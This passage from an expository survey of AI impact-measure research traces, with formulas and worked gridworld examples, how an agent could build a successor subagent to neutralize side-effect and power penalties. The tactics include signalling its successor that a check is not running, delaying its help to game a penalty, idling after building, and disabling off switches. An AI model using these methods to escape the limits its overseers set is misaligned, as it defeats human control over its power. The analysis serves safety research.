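The conveyor belt matters because, if the parts stayed where they are, the creator could do nothing on turn one, build an unconditional helper on turn two, and have it reach the button on turn four. Q_R(s, ∅) would then rise to 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, since what an agent can achieve includes what it can achieve by building things.

Disassembly is no longer enough to avoid a penalty. If the creator builds the conditional successor on turn one and then decides to pursue R, the successor takes itself apart on turn two, the creator rebuilds the parts into a plain helper on turn three, and the helper reaches the button on turn five. That is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590, so building the conditional successor incurs a penalty of 0.066. To avoid this, the creator can instead program the successor to respond to the pursuit of R by waiting one turn and then going to the button itself,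 arriving on turn four. The value is then 0.656 again, and the penalty is zero.

The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, raised a related worry in its summary of *Appendix*. Once an agent can build other agents, most of what it can achieve may depend on which ones it can build. A specialist that pursues a single R might be easier to build than a powerful generalist. An agent that used its time and materials to build the generalist would become worse at every R, and the penalty might prevent it from doing so. Armstrong replied that one successor is enough and can build any others itself. The newsletter's writer answered that the worry doesn't require building several.

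Whether this saves the penalty depends on how versatile the successor is. A generalist that can do the specialist's job just as quickly can take over that job when the creator pursues R, as in the example with the button. If the successor is slower, and the creator can't quickly turn it back into parts, the creator has lost something and the penalty will register the loss.

### Which policy counts as pursuing R?

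Under the rule, the successor must respond when its creator maximizes R, but what maximizes R depends on what the successor does. The commenter who called this circular asked Armstrong to use modal logic or to prove that some version of the definition wasn't circular. Armstrong replied that both robots can calculate the answer because both know the successor's program.

The table's last two rows show a gap in that reply. The successor there presses the button on turn three unless its creator is maximizing R. If walking to the button counts as maximizing R, then walking is worth 0.531 and sitting still is worth 0.729, so walking doesn't maximize R. If sitting still counts instead, the successor disassembles when the creator sits still, and the button stays unpressed. The creator would then do better to start walking, because the successor would press the button on turn three. Whichever policy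 counts as maximizing R, another one is better, so no calculation can produce a consistent answer.

The successor that seals the button off has the opposite problem, because two answers are consistent. If walking counts as maximizing R, then walking is worth 0.531 and everything else is worth zero, so walking is indeed best. If sitting still counts instead, the successor seals the button off as soon as the creator walks. Every policy is then worth zero, so sitting still is as good as any. Both robots could run the same calculation and settle on the second answer, and the creator would then incur the full penalty of 0.531.

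The four assumptions allow a solution that needs no modal logic. The rule can refer to the policy that would maximize R *if there were no successor*, which in the example is walking to the button. This definition doesn't depend on what the successor does, so it isn't circular. The policy is also still optimal once the successor exists, because walking is worth Q_R(s, ∅) and, by the third assumption, nothing else is worth more. Later in the same exchange, Armstrong suggests wiring the successor to get out of the way if its creator starts moving, which amounts to the same thing for a single button. The proof search described earlier is another solution for successors that have to work out the best route themselves.

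### Matching a world in which the creator never moved

Under the inaction baseline, the designers compare V_R in the current state with V_R(s′), where s′ is the baseline state. Having the successor disappear may no longer help, since the creator moved around and changed things before building it.

Armstrong therefore changed the successor's response. He assumed that when the creator pursues R, the successor has one policy that would give the creator at most V_R(s′) and another that would give it at least V_R(s′). The successor follows a policy in between, which should give exactly V_R(s′). It could reach that value by choosing how many turns to wait before helping or, if whole turns are too coarse, by tossing a weighted coin to decide whether to help at all.

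For example, suppose the creator started five moves from the button but is now seven moves away because it had to fetch the parts. The baseline value is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. Without a successor, the creator's current value would be 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478, so the penalty would be 0.112. Now suppose the successor could reach the button in four turns, and is programmed to wait one turn and then go there if the creator heads for the button. The successor would press the button on turn five, which makes the value 0.590 and removes the penalty. If the parts had been nearer the button, so that the creator was now only three moves away, the successor would instead delay the creator by two turns.

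Armstrong expected both kinds of policy to be available. If the creator leaves itself vulnerable, the successor can easily make it worse off by crippling it. The successor can probably also make the creator better off, because two robots can usually do more than one, though Armstrong granted that this may depend on R.

He also wrote that under this baseline π_free needs no limit at the building step, which seems too permissive. V_R takes the creator's best option just as Q_R does, so if the successor would press the button next turn whenever the creator sat still, sitting still would be worth 0.9 and the creator would be penalized for the difference. The construction still works if, for every R, π_free yields no more than V_R(s′).

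For some rewards, the successor may be unable to reach the baseline value, however much it helps. Armstrong answered that the penalty only has to be lower than for the creator's other actions, not zero. Most actions shift many values at once and can't be adjusted for each R, but an intelligent successor can respond to each R separately. He concluded that building it "would not only be permitted, but would be required" as the best way to reduce the penalty. This holds for a creator that has already disturbed the world or has a task to finish, but one that had done nothing from the start would have no penalty to reduce.

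### Rollouts, and a case the successor cannot recognize

Rollouts were meant to catch delayed effects, such as a helper that starts work after its creator has stopped acting. In Turner's version, the creator does nothing during the projected turns, but designers could instead have it follow any fixed policy π₀ before measuring how well it could pursue R.

Armstrong considered what happens when π₀ is something other than inaction, such as pacing back and forth. The creator gives its successor roughly this program:

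*While the creator follows π₀, preserve its ability to pursue R. As soon as it does anything else, act freely.*

In both projections the creator paces back and forth, the successor looks after its prospects, and the designers find no difference. In reality, the creator builds the successor and then stands still. Standing still departs from π₀, so it releases the successor. It is also the designers' baseline action, so it never incurs a penalty. The creator can therefore signal to its successor, without penalty, that this is not the check.

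The mathematics reduces to the earlier case. Write s⁽ʲ⁾ for the state that results from following π₀ for j turns from state s. One way to score a rollout is to take a weighted average of the creator's prospects along the way:

RV_R(s) = (1 − γ) × Σ over j of γʲ V_R(s⁽ʲ⁾), for j = 0, 1, 2, …

This average is again a single number for each state and each R, and a successor that can raise or lower V_R can also raise or lower the average.

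What the successor must do depends on how much it knows. In the designers' projection, the creator paces for a while and then switches to pursuing some R. A successor that has read the creator's whole policy knows from the first turn which R that will be and can prepare for it, but one that knows only that its creator is pacing has to keep the creator's prospects level for every R until the switch. That is much closer to the demand in Turner's 2018 objection, which no powerful successor seemed able to meet. Armstrong thought that which case applies depends on how the designers define their hypothetical, specifically on whether the imagined creator has already settled on its later goal.

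The trick fails if π₀ is inaction. The creator then does nothing in both the check and reality, so the successor can't tell the two apart and is never completely free. The trick also fails if the designers project the creator's actual policy, because the check then describes what really happens.

A commenter on the illustrated post pointed out that the creator would be penalised even for signalling with a small, harmless move, such as spinning on the spot. The designers compare a future in which the creator spun and then waited with one in which it only waited. The successor runs all over the place after the spin but stays within its limits without it, and that difference counts as the impact of spinning. Armstrong corrected the post and concluded in the same thread that designers should use one policy for both the baseline and the rollouts. The successor then can't distinguish the behaviour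 that goes unpenalised from the behaviour the designers check, because they are the same.

A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another post in Armstrong's series, argued that inaction rollouts considerably limit the problem of successors. If R gives a reward whenever any robot presses the red button, and the successor is going to press it, the rollout will include the press and the creator will be penalized for building the successor. Designers could ensure this by adding an auxiliary reward for reaching any state other than the one before the successor existed. The world stays the same if the creator builds nothing and waits, but changes if it builds a successor and waits, so the auxiliary reward would differ between the two cases.

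Armstrong objected that this would require a general definition of a subagent, which he considers impossible. The commenter replied that designers need to recognize only the starting state, which seems right. Armstrong's other objection is harder to answer. Penalizing the agent for building the successor isn't enough to prevent it, because the designers will set the penalty low enough for the agent to do *something*. Building a successor that finely controls the auxiliary rewards might incur a smaller penalty than any safe and useful action. The commenter's proposed reward does little about this, since almost any useful action also leaves the starting state.

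### Writing the program before attaching the legs

The proof lets the creator build its successor in one action, but a real agent would need many, and any of them could incur a penalty. The risk is greatest when the machine is nearly finished but its program is still undecided. The creator could then write "fetch the red button" into the program and switch the machine on, so the creator's attainable R would jump even if it did not intend to do this. Armstrong's remedy is to choose the successor's policy first and build the successor around it.

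In the illustrated post, the creator assembles the body without legs, programs it, and then attaches the legs. Armstrong advised programming the machine as early as possible and making the program hard to change. This way, the creator never has a mobile machine that would do whatever it was told.

He also gave a simpler program for the ordinary stepwise baseline: the successor does nothing for its first two turns and then acts freely. The red button could be almost anywhere, even right next to the machine. Finishing the successor takes at least one turn and stepping onto the button takes another, and the creator could have walked there in two turns anyway. The plan fails if the creator assembles the successor on top of the red button. This delay protects only short trips. If the button is eight squares away, a successor that starts acting on its third turn could still overtake the creator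 or get in its way, which would change the value of R. For longer trips, the successor needs a program that responds to its creator's actions.

The materials the creator uses and the place where it builds the successor also matter. If the creator uses up something it would have needed to pursue R, the successor has to make up for the loss whenever the creator pursues R. A creator that builds its successor in a narrow passage may block its own path to the button.

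### From a grid to the world

Armstrong said his argument was most open to criticism in the step from possible to practical. He knew that an agent could assemble a successor without penalty in some environments. For other environments, he argued that no one had proved it impossible, so a superintelligent agent could probably find a way. This is weak support, because the lack of an impossibility proof does not show how to build the successor, and an environment with thousands of auxiliary rewards might contain no sequence of steps that avoids the penalty.

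His other reasons are better. A rich environment imposes more constraints on the builder but also gives it more actions to choose from. He had found several solutions himself, and a more capable agent could search much further. And because nearly everything useful has some impact, building the successor only has to incur a smaller penalty than the alternatives. These reasons make the construction plausible for capable agents, but they don't show how often it would work.

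Adding rewards to the list makes π_free harder to choose, because the successor follows this one policy whenever the creator does nothing, and the policy must respect the limit for every R on the list. The successor's other responses don't get harder to choose, because when the creator pursues some R, the successor can see which one it is and use a response designed for that R alone. Armstrong thought that a π_free within the limits very likely exists, and that the challenge is to find one that is also good at the creator's real goal, R₀.

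The difficulty is greatest if the list contains R₀ itself, or something close to it. Suppose the button in the example is the blue one, which the creator wants pressed. A successor that arrives on turn three incurs a penalty of 0.198, the same as the unconditional helper, and programming it to disassemble when the creator walks doesn't reduce the penalty. The creator can avoid the penalty only if the successor arrives on turn six or later, which is no sooner than the creator could have arrived itself after waiting a turn. Turner later based a repair on this point, measuring power with the agent's own goal.

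## 2020: what the penalty still controls once the successor exists

A successor that can be built without incurring a penalty would be less worrying if the penalty still restrained it afterwards. Whether it does depends on the baseline and on whether the penalty counts gains in ability, losses or both. Armstrong's first analysis focused on the differences between impact measures. Krakovna pointed out that the baseline also mattered, and in mid-February 2020 Armstrong went through the combinations of baseline and measure.

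### Doing nothing for ever

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, a creator that has finished its successor can avoid all further penalties by doing nothing on every later turn, as in the teleporter corridor. The current state is then the same as the baseline state, so the distance between them is zero.

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that this holds for every deviation measure, including twenty billion questions, which compares a huge list of facts about the world. Suppose the successor halves the air pressure in Dhaka. The creator did nothing for the past turn, so the pressure also halves in the counterfactual where it does nothing, and the penalty is zero. This works even if the successor knows nothing about its creator.

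The argument assumes a deterministic world. If designers simulate the two branches separately in a random world, a coin may land heads in one and tails in the other, so the penalty partly measures how random the environment is. This doesn't help restrain the successor, and if designers compare averages instead, the penalty is zero again.

Rollouts don't help on these later turns either, because identical states followed by identical inaction stay identical. They can detect the successor only on the turn when the creator finishes it, since one projection then contains a working successor and the other doesn't. Armstrong concluded in the comments that inaction rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the successor starts.

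A creator may have its own reasons to want that change. On a winding road, a car crashes if its driver does nothing at a bend, so a stepwise penalty with rollouts can penalize a driving agent each time it turns the wheel. An agent that builds a driver and then sits idle incurs a penalty at most once, for the building. The commenter who raised this example considered the problem a general fault of rollouts that designers would have to fix anyway.

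*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the usual side-effects penalty as a deviation from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action. That description fits both baselines, but a successor affects them very differently. Under the inaction baseline, a creator that builds a successor and then goes idle has already made the world different from one in which it never acted, so going idle doesn't make the two states match.

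### The power of one and the power of two

For the inaction baseline, the result depends on how the penalty treats gains and losses. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave a general formula that covers both relative reachability and attainable utility. With the sign convention Armstrong used, it is

D(s; s′) = Σ over k of w_k f(V_k(s) − V_k(s′)).

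Here s is the current state and s′ the baseline state. The index k runs over whatever the designers measure, such as auxiliary rewards or states to reach, and w_k is the weight of each item. V_k(s) is the most of item k that the creator could get from s if it tried. The function f turns the difference, x, into a penalty, and there are three natural choices:

- f(x) = max(0, x) penalizes only gains in ability.
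- f(x) = max(0, −x) penalizes only losses.
- f(x) = |x| penalizes both, and is the sum of the other two.

Now suppose that a successor exists and follows σ(π_A) whenever the creator follows π_A. Write v_k(s, π_A, π_SA) for the amount of item k that results when the creator follows π_A and the successor follows π_SA. Armstrong defined the creator's excess power as

P_A = max over π_A of v_k(s, π_A, σ(π_A)) − V_k(s′).

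This is how far the creator could raise item k above the baseline value, given how its successor would respond. The excess power of the pair is

P_pair = max over π_A and π_SA of v_k(s, π_A, π_SA) − V_k(s′),

which is how far the two could raise it if both of them wanted nothing else. Designers would like to penalize the pair's power, but their formula contains only the creator's. The proof compares the two:

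1. Take the policy that is best for the creator, together with the successor's response to it. This combination is one of those covered by the maximum for the pair, so P_pair ≥ P_A for every k, whatever σ is.
2. A loss penalty never rises when excess power rises. So for every k, the loss penalty on the pair's power is at most the loss penalty on the creator's. With positive weights, the same is true of the sums.
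3. A gain penalty never falls when excess power rises. So the gain penalty on the pair's power is at least as large as the one on the creator's, and nothing limits how much larger it can be.

Designers who keep the creator's loss penalty small therefore also keep it small for the creator and successor together, even if they don't know that a successor exists, but this does not hold for a gain penalty.

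For example, let V_k be the chance that the creator could get a red button pressed before the episode ends, with no discounting. In the baseline state, this chance is 0.4. The creator has built a fast successor that ignores its orders and happens to stand in one of the creator's routes to the button, so the creator's chance on its own is now 0.3. If both robots headed to the button, the chance would be 0.9.

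| | Chance of pressing the button | Excess power | Gain penalty | Loss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator, given the successor's response | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both robots trying | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gain penalty is 0 although the two robots together have become far more capable. The loss penalty is 0.1 although together they have lost nothing, so its error is on the cautious side. If the designers use the absolute value, they penalize the creator by 0.1 for a weakness and by nothing for the increase of 0.5.

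### What the two actually do

The gain penalty still limits what the two robots actually achieve. V_k is a maximum over all the creator's policies, including the one it follows, so the pair's actual result can't exceed what the creator could achieve by trying. In the example, the red button will get pressed with a probability of at most 0.3. More generally, if the gain penalty is zero, the pair won't push any item on the designers' list above its baseline value. They may well be able to do so, however, because the penalty no longer limits what they could do.

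In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong shows the difference in a small maze. The creator starts eight moves from a red button, and nothing in the maze moves unless a robot moves it, so with γ = 0.9 the baseline value is always 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430. A gain penalty therefore applies whenever the creator is less than eight moves from the red button. The blue button, which the creator wants pressed, is nine turns away along a short corridor that passes close to the red button, or 28 turns away by a detour. On its own, the creator takes the detour. A successor can take the short corridor, so building one is worthwhile if construction takes fewer than 19 turns.

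Halfway there, the successor is one move from the red button, and its ability to press the button would be 0.9 if measured. The penalty uses only the creator's ability, which is still 0.430 because the successor doesn't obey the creator, so the creator would have to make the eight moves itself.

The detour avoids the penalty only because a one-way door next to the blue button stops a robot from turning back towards the red one. Without the door, the last part of the detour is also within eight moves of the red button, so a creator that itself presses the blue button can't avoid a penalty. Sending a successor then gives a lower penalty than any other way of getting the blue button pressed.

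The penalty still limits the successor when Armstrong moves the red button into the short corridor, where any robot passing through has to step on it. The creator could then get the button pressed by waiting. As the successor approaches, the creator's attainable value rises from 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478 to 1, and its excess power rises from about 0.048 to 0.570. With a heavy penalty, the successor has to take the long way round.

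The successor can easily satisfy this limit without keeping away from the button. In another variation, the auxiliary reward is given only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The successor walks onto the button, waits one extra turn and walks off, so the reward is never given. The creator would be penalized for crossing the same way, because the penalty is calculated as if the creator would switch to pursuing the reward, which would mean leaving after one turn.

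Armstrong described the effect as turning attainable utility into something like twenty billion questions. The rule then restricts what the agent changes rather than what it is able to change. In his teleporter example, under the inaction baseline, the successor still can't press the red button without a penalty for its creator, but it can acquire the power to teleport, which is what the designers were worried about.

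A commenter on *Appendix* disputed the comparison with twenty billion questions. Attainable utility can use auxiliary rewards defined on what a camera records, such as every linear function of its pixels, and the commenter thought a limit on those rewards was unlike a list of billions of facts about the world. This seems right, but it makes the problem worse for designers, because if the rewards concern only one camera's picture, the successor can satisfy the remaining limit by leaving that picture alone, whatever it does out of view.

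Armstrong gave a related warning. Designers choose the facts in the twenty-billion-question list so that almost any expansion by the AI will disturb some of them. Unless they choose the auxiliary rewards as carefully, the successor can probably become very powerful before it noticeably raises any of those rewards, and can then keep them at whatever level it chooses.

### Why a loss penalty favours obedience

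With a penalty on losses, the creator has the opposite incentive. In another version of the maze, the red button is 15 moves away, the successor's body has no legs, and the creator can make it mobile only by giving up its own. Suppose the creator hands over its legs to a successor that takes no orders. There are two possibilities:

- If the successor will not reach the red button within 15 turns, the creator, which can no longer move, can't get it pressed in time. If the button will never be pressed, its attainable value falls from 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.206 to zero, and it incurs a penalty of 0.206.
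- If the successor does reach the button in time, the creator's attainable value holds up or even rises on the way. But the button pays only once. After that the value is zero, and the penalty recurs every turn.

The creator can escape both by building a successor that obeys it. Because the creator could order the successor to the red button at any time, its attainable value stays high and the penalty stays at zero, even if it never gives that order and sends the successor past the red button to the blue one. A gain penalty therefore rewards a creator for giving up control of its successor, while a loss penalty rewards it for keeping control.

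When the penalty counts both increases and decreases, Armstrong's decomposition of the absolute value leaves two limits on the creator. The pair can't become too weak to achieve the items on the list, and it can't actually raise them too far. He compared this to someone who has to keep little cash in their pocket but can spend what they have and withdraw more with a bank card. In the maze, a creator that started eight moves from the red button could give its only legs to a successor that stays within eight squares of the button. The successor would go there on request, but take exactly eight turns to arrive.

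In the extreme case, the successor carries its disabled creator inside it. The creator can only do nothing or ask for more of some reward. The successor is committed to responding to each possible request just well enough to match the baseline, but the creator never makes one. Armstrong called this "the ultimate 'sub'agent" and said it amounts to the original agent with fewer restrictions.

### One proof, three measures

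Relative reachability as its designers first defined it penalizes only losses, and attainable utility penalizes both directions. Twenty billion questions doesn't fit the formula with V_k at all, because it compares facts about the world and involves no agent's best policy. The results are as follows:

| Measure | Stepwise baseline, after building | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Penalty vanishes | Penalty unchanged |
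| Relative reachability | Penalty vanishes | Penalty on losses extends to the pair |
| Attainable utility | Penalty vanishes | Penalty on losses extends to the pair; penalty on gains limits only what the pair does |

In the summary tables of *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong judges that, with the inaction baseline, a successor "mostly" neutralizes attainable utility and doesn't neutralize the other two measures.

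Attainable utility and relative reachability are indexical penalties, meaning that they depend on what one particular agent could do. With the inaction baseline, twenty billion questions refers to the agent only to set the baseline. The formula doesn't contain the creator's policy, so no σ can help.

This penalty doesn't stop the creator from building a successor, because a machine that sits in a laboratory and changes nothing on the list incurs no penalty. The creator has no reason to build one to avoid the penalty, though, since the successor's effects count as much as the creator's. Armstrong mentions one exception, a successor sent so far away that the list no longer covers what it does. But a creator that could send a successor there would gain just as much by going itself.

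Armstrong felt that these results damage the purpose of attainable utility more than that of relative reachability, because attainable utility was meant to keep an agent from gaining power and relative reachability to keep it from losing options. But he acknowledged that the formal result depends only on f. A commenter agreed that both measures have the same problem with excess power, and that they differ in practice because one is meant to keep that power low and the other to keep it high. Designers could therefore protect attainable utility by making it count only losses, or expose relative reachability by making it count gains. Changing what attainable utility measures wouldn't help. Giving it one reward for each state would make it almost the same as relative reachability, but the half that penalizes gains would still fail.

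Krakovna and colleagues had already tried relative reachability with both kinds of f, in gridworlds that contained no successors. Two of these were the conveyor belt with the vase and an environment with an off switch that would end the episode before the agent reached its goal. Here are their results for the inaction baseline, beside what follows from Armstrong's proof:

| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | Rescued vase | Off switch | Once a successor exists |
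|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only, no discounting | Agent leaves it safe | Agent disables it | Penalty extends to the pair |
| Losses only, with discounting | Agent puts it back on the belt | Agent disables it | Penalty extends to the pair |
| Gains and losses | Agent puts it back on the belt | Agent leaves it alone | Only the penalty on losses extends to the pair |

Disabling the switch only increases the agent's ability, so a penalty on losses doesn't cover it. The penalty on gains protected the off switch in these tests, but it is also the part that a successor undermines. The stepwise baseline had fixed the vase problem for every version, but it fails once the creator goes idle. None of these combinations passes every test and also stays fully effective against a successor.

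Even a loss penalty that extends to the pair may protect less than it appears to. Naiff and Goel argue that successors undermine reachability penalties indirectly, by making it possible to gain power. A powerful enough agent can have a large impact and still keep all its options. For example, it could smash every vase in a city if it could make identical ones afterwards. Naiff and Goel expect twenty billion questions to suffer less from this problem. One reason might be that a list of facts would register a city without vases for as long as it lasted, while an undiscounted reachability penalty registers only vases that nobody can bring back. Armstrong and Levinstein's own warning about an AI that controls every fact on the list still applies.

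### A boulder would do

The robots that walked the short corridor didn't need to read their creator's policy. The successor could be a clockwork toy that goes straight ahead, and Armstrong notes that it could even be a boulder. The creator pushes the boulder, and it rolls past the red button and stops on the blue one, which we assume a boulder can press. The creator can't steer the boulder once it is rolling, so the creator's ability to get the red button pressed stays the same, and so does the penalty.

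Adding the successor's own abilities to the formula is an obvious repair, but it requires a rule that counts a robot's options and ignores a boulder's, and physics doesn't supply one. The repair is meant to make the penalty reflect that a robot next to the red button could step onto it. Armstrong asks what it would mean to suppose that the boulder had decided to go south. The boulder's momentum makes this impossible, and a robot's program makes it just as impossible for the robot to act differently.

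The definition of the pair's power has the same difficulty. It takes a maximum over the successor's policies, but it is unclear which policies a machine with a fixed program has. If only the program it runs counts, the successor has one policy, and the pair's power is no greater than the creator's. In the earlier example, the pair reaches 0.9 only because the calculation includes programs the successor might have had. The proof is valid for any set of policies that contains the successor's responses, but the size of the gap between the creator's power and the pair's depends on the set chosen.

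Naiff and Goel point out that persuading a human would work as well as building a machine, and they compare this to an AI that talks its way out of confinement. The creator can even do without a helper by restricting its own future moves, like Armstrong's robot that blocked itself from going south. In the maze, the creator would only need to disable its own ability to turn while walking.

A successor can make the stepwise penalty vanish after the building step without reading policies. It can also escape a gain penalty this way if its work doesn't affect the auxiliary rewards. For a loss penalty, obeying spoken orders may be enough. Even a successor that carries its creator around only needs to hear its creator's request, because a creator that can only make requests reveals its whole policy with one.

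A successor that reads its creator's policy has an advantage while the creator can still move around and pursue any of the auxiliary rewards itself. The successor has to correct only the one reward its creator is pursuing. A boulder rolling through a crowded workshop, by contrast, will make some of those rewards easier to get and others harder, and the absolute-value penalty counts each change.

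## 2020–2023: repairs to the penalty and the replies to them

On 27 February 2020, three days after Armstrong's illustrated post, Turner proposed measuring an agent's power by its ability to achieve its own goal. In Armstrong's construction, the successor can hold its creator back without hurting the creator's real goal, because it does so only when the creator pursues a reward the creator doesn't really want. If the designers' list contains only R₀, the reward for the agent's actual task, a successor that holds its creator back also gets less of the reward the creator built it to get.

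### Measuring power with the agent's own goal

Turner put R₀ in place of the auxiliary rewards and then changed three more things.

- The old penalty treats reward that the agent collects this turn as an increase in ability. Turner counts only what the agent could still get afterwards. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if grabbing as much reward as possible in a single turn is safe.
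- Designers had divided the old penalty by the value of doing nothing, so it shrank as the agent became more powerful. Turner divides by what the agent would lose by idling for one turn.
- Low-impact plans often leave an agent less able to do its own task, and Turner didn't want to discourage them, so the new penalty counts only gains.

Write V₀(s) for the most R₀ the agent could get from state s, and Q₀(s,∅) for the most it could get if it first did nothing for a turn. Let s_a be the next state if it takes action a, and s_∅ the next state if it does nothing. The penalty for a is then

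λ × max(V₀(s_a) − V₀(s_∅), 0) / (V₀(s) − Q₀(s,∅)),

where λ sets the strength. If chance affects the next state, the formula uses averages.

For a robot eight squares from the blue button, with γ = 0.9, a step forward raises future reward by 0.9⁷ − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.048 compared with waiting. Idling would lose 0.9⁸ − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.043. The penalty is λ times the ratio of the first number to the second, or about 1.11λ. This ratio is 1/γ for every step of the direct route except the last, which incurs no penalty because its reward is immediate.

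The agent maximizes R₀ minus the penalty, and Turner proved that its ability to do so can't grow large while V₀ stays low. Let V_AUP(s) be the most the agent could get of R₀ minus the penalty. The penalty is never negative, so V₀(s) ≥ V_AUP(s) in every state. This holds whatever σ the creator writes, because V₀ is a maximum over all the creator's policies, including the one it actually follows.

However, V₀ may be high from the start, because it includes everything the agent could achieve by building things. An agent that could build a world-conquering successor in three turns already has a V₀ close to the maximum, so the bound doesn't restrict it. The formula can constrain the creator only on a turn when building improves its prospects more than waiting does.

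Turner tried the new penalty in the off-switch gridworld from the earlier experiments. With the old penalty, the agent disables its switch and finishes the level for any λ up to 1. Finishing earns a reward of 1 but ends the level, which removes all the auxiliary rewards and incurs a penalty of about λ. With the new penalty, the agent disables the switch only for λ up to 0.125, because the penalty now applies to following its best route to the goal. This is an improvement, but the level contains nothing the agent could use to build a successor.

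### One turn's delay

Armstrong replied in a private message, which Turner printed below the proposal, crediting a commenter called Ofer with first noticing the problem. Once the successor exists, the creator can still avoid all later penalties by doing nothing. So only the building has to look harmless, and the creator can arrange this with the following program, where N is the number of turns it needs to finish the successor:

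*If finished in N turns, restrain the creator for one turn, then maximize R₀. If finished in N + 1 turns, maximize R₀ immediately.*

In an example with N = 3, the creator has already written the program and needs three turns to assemble the machine, which can then press the blue button in two turns. The creator is too far from the button to reach it sooner itself. A plain successor heads for the button as soon as it is assembled, while a delaying successor follows the program above.

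| | Finished | Sets off | Button pressed | Value after turn one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain successor, no pause | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 |
| Plain successor, one pause | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 |
| Delaying successor, no pause | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 |
| Delaying successor, one pause | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 |

With the plain successor, building is worth more than pausing on each of the three turns, and the penalty on each turn is 1.11λ. With the delaying successor, building and pausing are worth the same on every turn, so the numerator of Turner's formula is zero. The creator gets its reward one turn later, which reduces its discounted return by about 0.06, but it avoids about 2.7λ in discounted penalties. It therefore does better with the delaying successor for any λ above roughly 0.02.

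However, no action in this example is better than pausing, so the formula's denominator, V₀(s) − Q₀(s,∅), is also zero, and Turner's rule then has the agent do nothing. The creator would have to pause on turn one. Building would then be better than pausing again, and the creator would incur the usual 1.11λ penalty on each of the next three turns. Armstrong assumed only that building is *close to* optimal, so there may be a slightly better action that the creator doesn't take. If there is one on every turn, the denominator stays above zero and the penalty vanishes. Armstrong proved that a creator can make building and pausing score the same, but it is only plausible that a real creator could exploit this under the final formula.

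Turner agreed that the problem remained, but expected somebody to solve it because critics had declared the method unworkable several times, and each time the fault had turned out to be a design choice that Turner could change. Armstrong expected the opposite because, after years of building impact measures and breaking them, he felt that they all failed for the same reason, though he couldn't say what it was.

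### A pandemic with no gain in power

Krakovna objected that the new penalty no longer prevents side effects. A penalty on losses that uses random auxiliary rewards can protect a vase, because breaking the vase puts some of those rewards out of reach. A penalty on the agent's ability at its own task can't do this even in principle, unless the task involves vases.

She imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. The AI would incur a penalty for reading a biology textbook, because that would make it better at designing viruses. If one of its viruses escaped and killed most life on Earth, it would incur no penalty, because the pandemic would not improve its ability to design them.

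Turner accepted that the new version would do badly on side-effect tests, but thought seeking power might be the main way a superintelligent system would do harm, since it would avoid breaking vases for as long as people had power over it. Krakovna wasn't convinced, because the other disasters people worry about, such as accidental nuclear war, don't require anybody to take over the world.

She also expected the agent to be useless, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. Because the task and the penalty depend on the same reward, the agent would either do nothing or simply maximize R₀, depending on λ. The robot eight squares from the blue button behaves this way. Walking there earns 0.43 and incurs a total penalty of about 5.2λ, so the robot takes the direct route at full speed if λ is below about 0.08 and never sets out if λ is higher. Krakovna suggested a test with three possible outcomes: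 the agent puts a strawberry on a plate, puts a strawberry on a plate and takes over the world, or does nothing. Designers would need to show that some setting produces the first.

Shah doubted that the underlying idea made sense. Turner had compared it to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel with fewer defects. Turner thought these were good questions and later acknowledged that the equations didn't work as well as hoped. I think Krakovna and Shah had the stronger arguments. Turner's version makes the penalty harder for a successor to defeat, but it does so by measuring something that matters less to people.

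### A reward that any active successor would trigger

In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna proposed an answer to the successor problem that kept the auxiliary rewards. She suggested including a reward for leaving the starting state, which any active successor would trigger during an inaction rollout. If the world stays still while the creator does nothing, this proves that building the successor incurs a penalty. If the world changes by itself, it leaves the starting state with or without a successor, so designers have to find a reward that only the successor would trigger.

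Armstrong replied that building the successor only has to incur a smaller penalty than the other useful things the creator could do. Suppose a job is worth 1 to the creator. It can do the job itself in 20 actions, each with an impact of 0.04, or build a successor with a one-off impact of 0.5 and then sit idle. Doing the job itself is worth 1 − 0.8λ, and building the successor is worth 1 − 0.5λ. Designers start with a high λ and lower it until the creator does something useful. Building the successor becomes worthwhile once λ falls below 2, but doing the job itself doesn't until λ falls below 1.25. The first useful thing the designers see the creator do is therefore to build a successor.

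I chose these numbers to illustrate Armstrong's point. With other numbers, building the successor would incur a larger penalty than doing the job, so his reply is a plausibility argument. Krakovna agreed that designers have to compare the two penalties, and said she had only wanted to show that the creator still incurs some penalty.

In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong also considered a stricter way to score rollouts. Designers who compare average prospects over the projected turns can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose the creator's prospects are 0.5 on both of two projected turns without a successor, and 0.7 and then 0.3 with one. With equal weights, the averages are the same, so the penalty is zero. If designers instead average the absolute differences on each turn, the penalty is 0.2. To avoid a penalty, the successor then has to keep its creator's prospects at the baseline on every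 turn, but only while the creator might still be following the projected policy.

Krakovna doubted that a successor could do this for every auxiliary reward and every length of projection unless it did nothing. Armstrong answered that the successor needs to do so only in the projected cases, and that the creator could rule these out early with a signal. He did not prove that the successor could tell soon enough which reward its projected creator would pursue.

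### An option the robot never wanted

In July 2020, Krakovna, who posts as Vika, returned to the choice of baseline in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. Under the stepwise baseline, a robot that opens the front door on its way to the shop has no reason to close it, because the door now stays open by default. Similarly, a car that has accelerated keeps rolling if its driver does nothing, so the baseline gives the driver no reason to brake for a pedestrian. Rollouts penalize the driver for accelerating but don't reward removing the danger afterward.

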